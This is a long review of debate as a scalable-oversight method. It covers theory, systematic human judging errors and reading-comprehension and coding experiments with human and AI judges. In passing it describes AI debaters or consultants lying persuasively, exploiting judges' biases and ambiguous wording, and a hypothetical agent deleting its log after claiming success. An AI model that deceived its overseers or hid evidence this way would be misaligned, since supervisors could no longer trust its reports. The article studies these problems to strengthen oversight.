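Suppose someone tosses a coin and shows it to Alice and Bob but not to the judge. Alice says it landed heads, and Bob says tails. Irving and colleagues use a hidden coin as an example of something nobody can usefully debate. The debaters could say exactly the same things whether Alice is honest or lying. The judge would read the same transcript in both cases and give the same verdict, which would be wrong in one of them. With a fair coin, the judge is right half the time, however long the debate runs.

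A tiny amount of real evidence can change this. In a game on an OpenAI website, two people saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was. The judge couldn't see the photo, but each debater could reveal one pixel. If one debater lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal that pixel and win. If the other didn't, the judge could infer that the claim was true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) cautioned that this might not carry over to AI debaters. For example, the judge could ask both players to name as many details of the photo as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar but may not be for an AI.

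Developers can sometimes make a question possible to settle by preserving the evidence. If an AI agent says that its experiment ran without errors but has deleted the log, two copies of the agent could argue forever about what the log contained. A single line of the log might settle the question if a separate system had saved the file.

When there is no evidence to show, the best outcome is an admission of ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully defends the claim that a question is unanswerable. Alice could say that the judge has no way to learn how the coin landed, and Bob would need some evidence to beat her. But debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins. Developers would notice that failure, but they might miss the opposite one, in which Alice gives an answer when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob can't prove that she should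 have.

Questions about the future have a similar problem. Debaters asked whether an epidemic will grow over the next month can only simulate it. Suppose cases rise or fall each day with equal probability. Alice could present a simulation in which they rise on all 30 days, which has a chance of about one in a billion. Narrowing the dispute to a single day would not expose her, because a rise on any one day is plausible. The shared random draw that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023 prevents Alice from choosing the daily outcomes. A debate can then settle what the model of the epidemic predicts, but whether the model is right remains open until the month is over.

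### Knowledge without an argument

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the strange behaviour of a slinky, a loosely coiled toy spring. Videos showed clearly what happens, so the debaters knew the right answer, but neither they nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. The researchers decided to avoid such questions, because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater can only appeal to observation.

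Barnes and Christiano worked on the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from patterns in data. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but AI systems may know many things by generalising from patterns. Barnes and Christiano also thought that human experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend to a layperson with an explicit argument.

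This matters for safety because Barnes and Christiano want an AI system to disclose the consequences it expects from a plan it recommends. Suppose a system has learned from thousands of construction projects and expects a new bridge design to run into trouble. It may have no chain of reasons to offer, while its opponent can give several plausible reasons why the design is sound. The debaters may not know of any argument that a person could follow, whereas an argument that is too long to write at least exists in principle.

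The debaters could instead argue about the system's track record. A judge can check, for example, whether 900 of its 1,000 forecasts about earlier projects were right. But this record supports the new forecast only if the new bridge resembles the earlier projects, and the system may recognise that resemblance through the same patterns it can't explain.

Barnes and Christiano suggest filling the gap with a different method, called learning the prior or imitative generalisation. A computer searches for a written set of background beliefs that people find plausible and can use to predict known data. People then use these beliefs to answer new questions. In the bridge example, the beliefs might describe warning signs that engineers had overlooked, and debaters could then argue about them. The method works only for patterns that someone can put into words.

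Sometimes an argument exists but depends on a concept the judge lacks. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 99% of cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Many judges would assume that a positive result means the patient is almost certainly ill. A debater can correct them by counting people, without teaching probability theory. Among 10,000 people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only one in six people who test positive is ill.

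Some concepts can't be translated into counting. Irving and colleagues think it plausible that complex arguments will depend on ways of reasoning that no one knows today. A debater would then have to convince the judge that the reasoning is sound before using it, which might be impossible.

### Why the proofs treat people as a black box

Nobody can inspect human judgement the way they can inspect a program's code, so theorists want their results about debate to hold for any black-box source of judgement. They call this property relativisation.

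This requirement excludes the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows how a single untrusted system can prove the answer to any question in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "A and B" becomes A × B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). These formulas also work for other numbers, so if A is 2 and B is 3, "A and B" equals 6. The judge uses such numbers to catch lies. A false formula can match the true one at every combination of 0s and 1s the judge tries, but it differs from the true one at almost all other numbers.

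Suppose the calculation includes a person's verdict on whether a contract clause is fair. A computer stores the clause as a string of 0s and 1s, and the method would replace some of them with numbers such as 2 and 3. The result is no longer a clause, so a person can't judge it. Two competing debaters avoid this problem because they narrow their dispute to an ordinary question about a real clause.

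The requirement doesn't exclude every method that uses a single AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* avoids it by restricting the calculations, for example to those whose result stays the same when a few answers change. The requirement also doesn't matter for questions that a program can settle without human judgement, because the older theorem applies to them.

A proof that holds for any black box also holds for one that gives wrong answers, so Buhl and colleagues must separately assume "good human input" in their safety case.

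### Errors that judges share

Suppose a debate is about whether a new safety method will still work on a more capable AI model. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research. Irving worries that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

A majority vote of 101 reviewers is right about 98% of the time if each reviewer has an independent 60% chance of judging correctly, because random errors largely cancel out. But if optimism gives each reviewer a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Irving and Askell note that Condorcet's jury theorem covers both cases. A larger panel makes the result more predictable, but it can't correct an error that most of its members share.

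More debates don't help if they keep ending in questions that people get wrong. Irving points out that if people are biased, even exploring every branch of the argument tree could be unsafe. The error is then in that full computation, which debate is meant to speed up.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One difficulty is combining correlated evidence, and the paper warns that debate has no good method for doing this. Suppose five tests of an AI model each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 3,125. If they always fail together, it is 1 in 5. An honest debater can point out that the tests overlap, but the judge still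 has to decide how much they overlap.

Evaluators' biases add to the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues treat confirmation bias as a challenge for scalable oversight in general.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed a partial remedy for human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Bob chooses a rule for rejecting up to that fraction of human answers, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace it with his own. Alice has to defend her claim despite these replacements.

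For example, suppose ε is 1%, and 0.8% of all questions are about whether a safety result carries over to a more capable model. Bob can reject all of them. Alice must then defend the safety method without relying on anyone's optimism about such results. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size.

The protocol shows which conclusions depend on human answers that could be wrong, but not which of those answers are wrong. If Alice can defend neither a claim nor its opposite, developers learn that they shouldn't rely on a debate about it.

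Bob's rule could be far too large to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Before the debate, the judge asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. If he rejected 5% instead of the permitted 1%, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 rejections instead of 3. During the debate, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject each human answer and resets him every time, so he can't adapt his rule to the argument. But Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving didn't know how to let him build the rule gradually.

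It also matters which questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate towards that 1%. If Bob may reject only 1% of the questions that come up in debates, most of the errors get through. If he may instead reject 1% of ordinary questions, he can reject all of the strange ones, but true claims that depend on them also fail. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

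In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. For example, suppose an oracle can tell whether any computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. If Bob can choose his rule after seeing the question, he can reject all of the oracle's answers relevant to that program, since they concern only a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice could then win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle.

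The reply to Dai offered two ways to choose ε. Teams of experts could spend more time on some questions to estimate roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. Or developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. The reply said this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the most caution that still allows progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* presents the whole protocol as a partial mitigation.

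### Judges below the threshold

A judge must also be able to change their mind for good reasons. People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds convincing because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers, since cats need water too.

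Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. If the judge is good enough, strong debaters will expose the judge's biases and supply missing reasoning. If the judge is too weak, they will learn to exploit those biases. Debate would then help when the judge's ability is above some threshold and do harm when it is below, and better debaters would make both effects stronger.

They suggest testing this by asking whether an employer should call back a job applicant. In an earlier experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. In a debate, one side could point out that an objection rests on the applicant's name, and some judges would then drop the objection. A judge who welcomed the prejudice might instead become more confident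 in it. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't change the answer.

Irving and Askell stress that the threshold is only an intuition. The range between good and bad judges could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much that even strong judges fall below it on many questions.

Irving and Askell's main reply is to select and train better judges. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study led by Philip Tetlock, found some amateurs who consistently outperformed many professionals, and Irving and Askell hoped to find similar "superjudges" for debate. Brief training in probability also improved people's forecasts for a year or two. Instructions may matter too, since Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when asked what is known rather than what they believe.

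Researchers can measure a judge's ability only on questions with known answers, but debate is most useful on questions without them. For debate to work there, the judge's skill would have to carry over. UK AISI still bases part of its list of open research problems on the questions that Irving and Askell raised in 2019.

### Ambiguous questions and conflicting values

A competent judge can also answer a different question from the one the debaters have in mind. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about whether two classes of computing problems are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't know about it. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

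Some questions have no good yes-or-no answer even when everyone understands them. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald", which is awkward to call either true or false because France has no king. They therefore asked judges which answer was better instead of which was true, so "France has no king" beats both "yes" and "no".

Asking which answer is better solves the problem of wording but weakens the verdict. A comparison always produces a winner, even if both answers are bad, whereas the judge of a debate about truth can reject both answers if they are false. The judge also has to weigh accuracy against usefulness, and judges may differ in how they do so. The theorems about debate assume that each question has a correct answer, or at least that people give each answer with a fixed probability, so they don't guarantee that the "better" answer is right.

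If the judges have different values, there may not even be a best answer. Suppose a city has money for a hospital, a tram line or a park, and three judges rank the options as follows:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | Tram | Park |
| 2 | Tram | Park | Hospital |
| 3 | Park | Hospital | Tram |

Two of the three judges prefer the hospital to the tram, two prefer the tram to the park, and two prefer the park to the hospital. Whatever Alice proposes, Bob can name an option that a majority prefers. More rounds can correct factual errors, such as a wrong estimate of the tram's cost, but the judges may still disagree even when they know all the facts.

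A debate can still establish where the disagreement lies. "Most judges prefer the hospital to the tram, but no option beats both others" is a factual claim, and more useful to the city than a verdict for whichever debater spoke last. Irving and Askell would consider an AI system aligned if it recognised such disagreements and either chose an action reasonable on every view or left the decision to further human discussion. They believe waiting is usually a safe fallback, but acknowledge exceptions, such as when a driver's brakes have failed and the driver must immediately swerve left or right. UK AISI lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

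### Conditions for a suitable question

A question is suitable for debate only if it meets these conditions:

- The judge can check some relevant evidence that the debaters can't fake. Otherwise the judge has to guess, as with the hidden coin.
- The debaters can justify the answer in steps that a person can follow. Otherwise a system that knows the answer from patterns in data may lose to one with a plausible false argument.
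- The argument is short enough to write out or stable enough to check by sampling. Otherwise a flaw may go undetected, or a true claim may fail.
- People judge the leaf questions correctly, or the conclusion survives the errors they share. Otherwise the debate reproduces those errors.
- The judge can abandon a mistaken belief when a debater gives a good reason. Otherwise stronger debaters may only become better at exploiting it.
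- The question has a clear meaning, and the answer doesn't depend on values that the judges dispute. Otherwise the verdict may change with the wording or the choice of judges.
- The debaters may answer that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise the judge must choose a winner even when neither answer is justified.

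## How long were real debates, and did more rounds help?

Questions about a short story meet most of these conditions. The debaters can quote the text, a careful reader can find the right answer, and the judge rarely has an opinion beforehand. Several teams have used such questions to test debate with human judges, and one also varied the number of rounds in debates judged by AI.

### Stories that the judge has not read

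*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, typically about 5,000 words long. The researchers gave five people 45 seconds per question to skim the text, search it for keywords and answer. They classed as hard the 3,360 questions that most of the five got wrong. When three people read the text with no time limit, their majority answer was right on 89% of these hard questions.

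The original questions have four possible answers. Debate experiments usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In most of the experiments, the debaters have read the story and the judge hasn't. This difference stands in for the gap in knowledge between a future AI system and its human supervisor.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A single consultant who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but has no second expert. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model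 learns only to sound truthful.

Consultancy is in one respect an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who believes every consultant is right only 50% of the time. An ordinary AI assistant may be right far more often, so debate could beat consultancy without being more accurate than asking a good assistant.

### One and two turns of argument

The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to 1,472 questions, without rebuttals. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each.

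The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the arguments and quotes. They could also look at the story, unlike judges in later experiments. The same workers answered other questions with the story and quotes but no arguments, or with the story alone.

The questions fell into three groups, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answers. Quotes raised accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. Across the groups, accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotes, and 68% to 72% with quotes and arguments.

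Time pressure seems to have made little difference, though it is an obvious possible explanation for the result. A pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds found almost no difference between them. Half of the judges' answers came within 57 seconds, although two arguments with three quotes each can reach 2,500 characters, or about 440 words, which takes nearly two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In a survey of 91 of the judges, nearly a quarter also said that they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

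*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether debate had failed to help because it lacked rebuttals. The team hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship, and the right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The dishonest writer claimed that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. The writer of the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

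The 16 judges this time were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments, when they were right 72.8% of the time, and again after the rebuttals, when they were right 72.2% of the time. With the story and quotes but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

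The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Between the two judgements, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% when judges saw arguments and from 63.3% to 66.7% when they saw none, so the rebuttals may not explain the first rise.

Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments at more than 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the rebuttals in the sample responded directly to the opposing argument.

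### Debates with no fixed end

Michael and colleagues didn't let the judge read the story, but they did let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The software marked genuine quotes, so debaters couldn't invent evidence. A consultant could write twice as much, so the maximum length of a round was the same as in a debate.

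After each round, the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer. The judge's score rose with the probability given to the right answer and fell slightly with each extra round. A judge who had put 80% on the right answer would improve their score with another round only if it raised that figure to at least about 83%.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. They had started almost every debate close to 50–50. Even a perfect judge would reach only an estimated accuracy of about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

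The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and the consultancies 4.0. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, measured in rounds. But the two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round, while a consultant wrote about 1,000. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so debate judges had only about 11% less expert text to read. The difference in quoted evidence was larger, with debates revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%.

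These debates can't show directly whether extra rounds help. Judges stopped when they felt sure enough, so the long debates were probably the difficult ones. Extra rounds might have prevented some wrong verdicts, since a quarter of them came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8% of wrong verdicts, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Estimating how much this would help would also require knowing how often judges who stopped early were right.

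The possibility of another round may also affect debaters, even if that round never happens. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters didn't know which statement would be their last, so a lie always risked a reply. In the two-turn study, nobody could answer a misleading rebuttal. Michael and colleagues think the risk of a reply may have made the arguments more honest, but they didn't test this separately.

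The team also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time in the debates and 80% in the consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was poor at both debating and lying. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is imperfect because the team collected debates from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July.

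### AI debaters and up to six rounds

AI debaters did better a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per statement and 900 words in total. Software again verified the quotes. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on debates and consultancies covering 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test on other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

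Some debates were interactive, with the judge able to ask questions between rounds, while in others the judge only read a finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate in both, which surprised the researchers because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Khan and colleagues tested whether more rounds helped AI judges by having GPT-4-Turbo debate 400 questions for up to six rounds. The accuracy of the strongest judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, stayed about the same as debates grew longer, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. The best results came after one or two rounds. They still chose three rounds for their other experiments, so that debaters could criticise their opponent in round two and answer criticism in round three.

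Consultancy, by contrast, improved with extra rounds. The researchers think this happened because the AI judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant after asking more questions. In a debate, the opponent already asks the difficult questions.

The length of each statement also seems to have had little effect on human judges' accuracy. In an earlier trial with 32 questions, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350 words. Accuracy in non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all their trials with GPT-4 models, so tripling the length can't have made a large difference. But of the 16 judges who filled in a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, and 44% wanted more than three rounds.

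More rounds didn't help, perhaps because a fourth round is useful only if the honest debater presents new evidence. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater repeated old quotes instead of using it.

Khan and colleagues got more out of extra computation by using it to write better statements. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each statement, and another model picked the most persuasive one. A three-round debate with six statements therefore takes at least 96 drafts, and the judge sees six of them. Writing more than about 16 drafts per statement didn't make debaters more persuasive. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive across 20 combinations of models and methods, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

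Accuracy also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when the researchers combined up to six human verdicts on the same question and gave confident verdicts more weight. There were only 47 questions, so the combined verdicts were still wrong on one or two.

### Why the early and later results differ

| Study | Human judges | Rounds | Judge's view of the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
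|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | 1 | full text for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotes only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | 2 | full text for up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with quotes only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | 2.7 on average | quotes only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 3 | quotes only | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

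The later studies in this table had longer debates, but they also hid the story from the judge, used different debaters and compared debate with a different baseline, so the table doesn't show whether longer debates work better. Michael and colleagues also let the judge ask questions, and they warn that their accuracy figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

Questions from the judge made no difference in the 2024 study, and extra rounds didn't help its AI judges. A lack of questions or of a third round is therefore unlikely to fully explain the earlier failure, although nobody has repeated the six-round test with human judges.

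The information gap between judges and debaters is a more likely explanation. Judges in the 2022 studies could answer about two thirds of the questions by skimming, so an argument could help only by adding something they couldn't find themselves. Judges in later studies knew only what the debaters showed them of the story. Khan and colleagues also found that debate generally didn't help when the judge had the same information and ability as the debaters.

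The comparison matters just as much. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add to well-chosen quotes, while the later studies measured what an opponent adds when the expert may be dishonest. Both findings can be true, and an experiment with AI judges in the 2024 study suggests that they are. Judges who saw only the debaters' quotes were much more accurate than those who also saw the arguments, so the arguments helped the dishonest debater. Judges who saw only the arguments did worst. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a debate without them unnatural to read.

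On this evidence, debate helps mainly because each side can show the judge what the other would leave out. Consultancy has no opposing side to do this. In the 2023 study, judges failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the human consultancies they got wrong.

### Human minutes per verdict

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements, including those from training and trials, and report over a thousand hours of judging time. That is an average of at least nine minutes per judgement across debates and consultancies, some of them interactive. Reading a 900-word transcript takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute, so judges spent much of their time on other things, such as thinking and writing explanations.

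The other studies give a rougher picture:

- In the one-turn study, the median was 57 seconds after the judge opened the story and arguments.
- In the pilot of the two-turn study, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds over the opening arguments and 56 seconds over the rebuttals, or about two minutes altogether. They couldn't see the story during this time.
- Sessions in the 2023 study averaged about 1,000 words. Reading them takes about four minutes, and the judge also had to write comments and questions.

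Reading a 5,000-word story takes about 21 minutes, so a nine-minute debate saves more than half of the judge's time on a single question. The saving disappears when there are several questions about the same story. Pang and colleagues estimate that their workers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a story, answer 20 questions and rate each one. Subtracting the reading time leaves less than two minutes per question. At that rate, reading the story and answering three questions is quicker than judging three debates. Judging debates on all 20 questions would take about three hours.

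Combining six verdicts would take about 56 minutes per question, long enough for one person to read the story twice. This figure excludes the debaters' time. That is reasonable for AI debaters but not for human debaters, who would have to read the story themselves.

A debate over a large body of evidence could save far more time if the transcript stays short, but we can learn little about this from the experiments. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that process long texts, includes 202 QuALITY questions and reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text. A few quotes can settle such a question, but they may not be enough to decide whether 300 studies support a drug, because each side could keep quoting sound studies without changing the overall balance of evidence.

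Short transcripts also leave little room for obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues didn't find these to be a significant problem, but their debates lasted fewer than three rounds on average and used quotes that anyone could check. The physics arguments from 2020 had dozens of steps and no text to check them against.

### Newer debaters

An experiment with trained debaters gives some support to the finding that extra rounds add little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared a model trained for two-turn debates with one trained for single-turn debates. Judges were equally accurate with both, even though they saw less material in the single-turn debates.

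These results come from old models, and better ones could remove several of the reasons extra rounds didn't help. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost track of long debates, but GPT-4-Turbo didn't, so a stronger judge might benefit from a fourth or fifth round. A debater that searches the story more thoroughly would also have new evidence to present instead of repeating itself. Debate results improved quickly between the 2023 and 2024 studies. In 2023, judges did no better with GPT-4 debates than with consultancy, while in 2024, debates using GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts per statement gave judges an advantage of ten percentage points.

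Better models may also be better at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues tested models whose training had encouraged honesty, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model was equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if people weren't confident in their initial answers. Judges in the QuALITY experiments also start out unsure, because they haven't read the story.

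The 2026 experiments had no opposing debater, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They make it more important to know whether an opponent can still restore the truth's advantage when both sides are very persuasive, and how many rounds that takes. A useful test would vary only the number of rounds and keep the judges, questions and quotes the same. It would also need to record the judge's time, since a fourth round that raises accuracy by one point might be worth less than a second judge.

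## On which tasks has debate helped a weaker judge?

Debate suits questions about stories well because a short quote can settle the answer and software can confirm that the quote is real. Questions in mathematics, code and science can't be settled this way, and results on those tasks are less consistent.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the first broad comparison. The Google DeepMind team took 128 questions from each of nine data sets and gave every question one right and one wrong answer. The data sets fall into three groups:

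- Three were reading tasks, in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.
- Five had no hidden material. They covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science.
- One consisted of college questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). Each judge also answered the questions alone, which shows whether debate adds anything to what the judge already knows.

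Debate beat consultancy but did less well when compared with judges answering alone. On the reading tasks, it helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate with debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions.

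Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result provides little evidence about supervising a stronger system. Debate brought a small gain or none for the other two judges, which were between these two in capability.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Half were about logic puzzles, which list some made-up facts and rules about a character and ask what follows from them. In 11 of these 12, the judge itself made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. In six of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited its answer.

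Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models' training is part of the problem. Users mostly ask models questions, so training gives models a lot of practice at answering and little at judging arguments. Training them to judge debates might improve the results, but the team didn't test this.

### Does a hidden text flatter debate?

On the reading tasks, the researchers withheld the text from the judge. A judge who can't see the text starts out close to guessing, so almost any relevant quote helps. Kenton and colleagues also tried giving judges the full text, and this worked better than debate even for the weakest judge, so debate made up for only part of what judges lost by not seeing the text.

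The software that checks quotes also helps the judge. No similar tool marks the valid steps in a physics argument, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that supervisors of superhuman AI would have one.

One defence of these experiments is that a real supervisor can't simply read the text either. An AI agent may read 300 papers or produce 50,000 lines of logs, and a person with time to read all of it would have less need for debate.

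This defence only applies when the judge lacks facts rather than skill. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an information gap a poor proxy for a gap in ability, because a judge who has all the facts can still fall for a lie too sophisticated to see through. A layperson can look at an entire X-ray and still miss the fracture. People who supervise AI agents will face both problems, but the reading experiments test only the lack of facts.

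### Choosing a fair comparison

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating this baseline shows little more than the value of hearing both sides.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The AI chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent could reply, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones.

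On the reading tasks, judges were less accurate overall with debate than with a consultant that chose its own answer. But a less accurate judge may be more useful as a safety check if it accepts fewer errors. Suppose an AI answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees is right 84 times but accepts all 16 errors. A more critical judge who rejects ten of the errors and 14 of the right answers is right 80 times and accepts six errors.

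Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case of this, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. Such a judge would score well with today's mostly truthful models but provide no supervision. The researchers propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives a truthful AI's answer a probability of 80% and a lying AI's answer 60%, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers 100%, so the score is zero.

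The researchers tried a version of this measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate favored the truth more than any other method they tested. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the consultant could use the conversation to mislead the judge. The researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration, and the problems were easy enough that a capable model could solve most of them unaided.

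### Grading code and puzzles

The coding task in the 2024 comparison used short Python solutions to school mathematics problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used much harder tasks: 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

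One AI, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second AI, the critic, says whether it agrees and explains why. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither AI has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The consultancy comparison has a proposer but no critic.

The researchers score judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 programs work, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but gets a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100.

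| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

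Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This matters if the verdicts serve as training rewards, because a model rewarded for a faulty program learns to write more programs like it.

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain why debate failed for two of the pairs. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate, even though the gap between them (65% and 52% of the programming problems solved on their own) was wider than the gap between the two larger Qwen models (74% and 65%).

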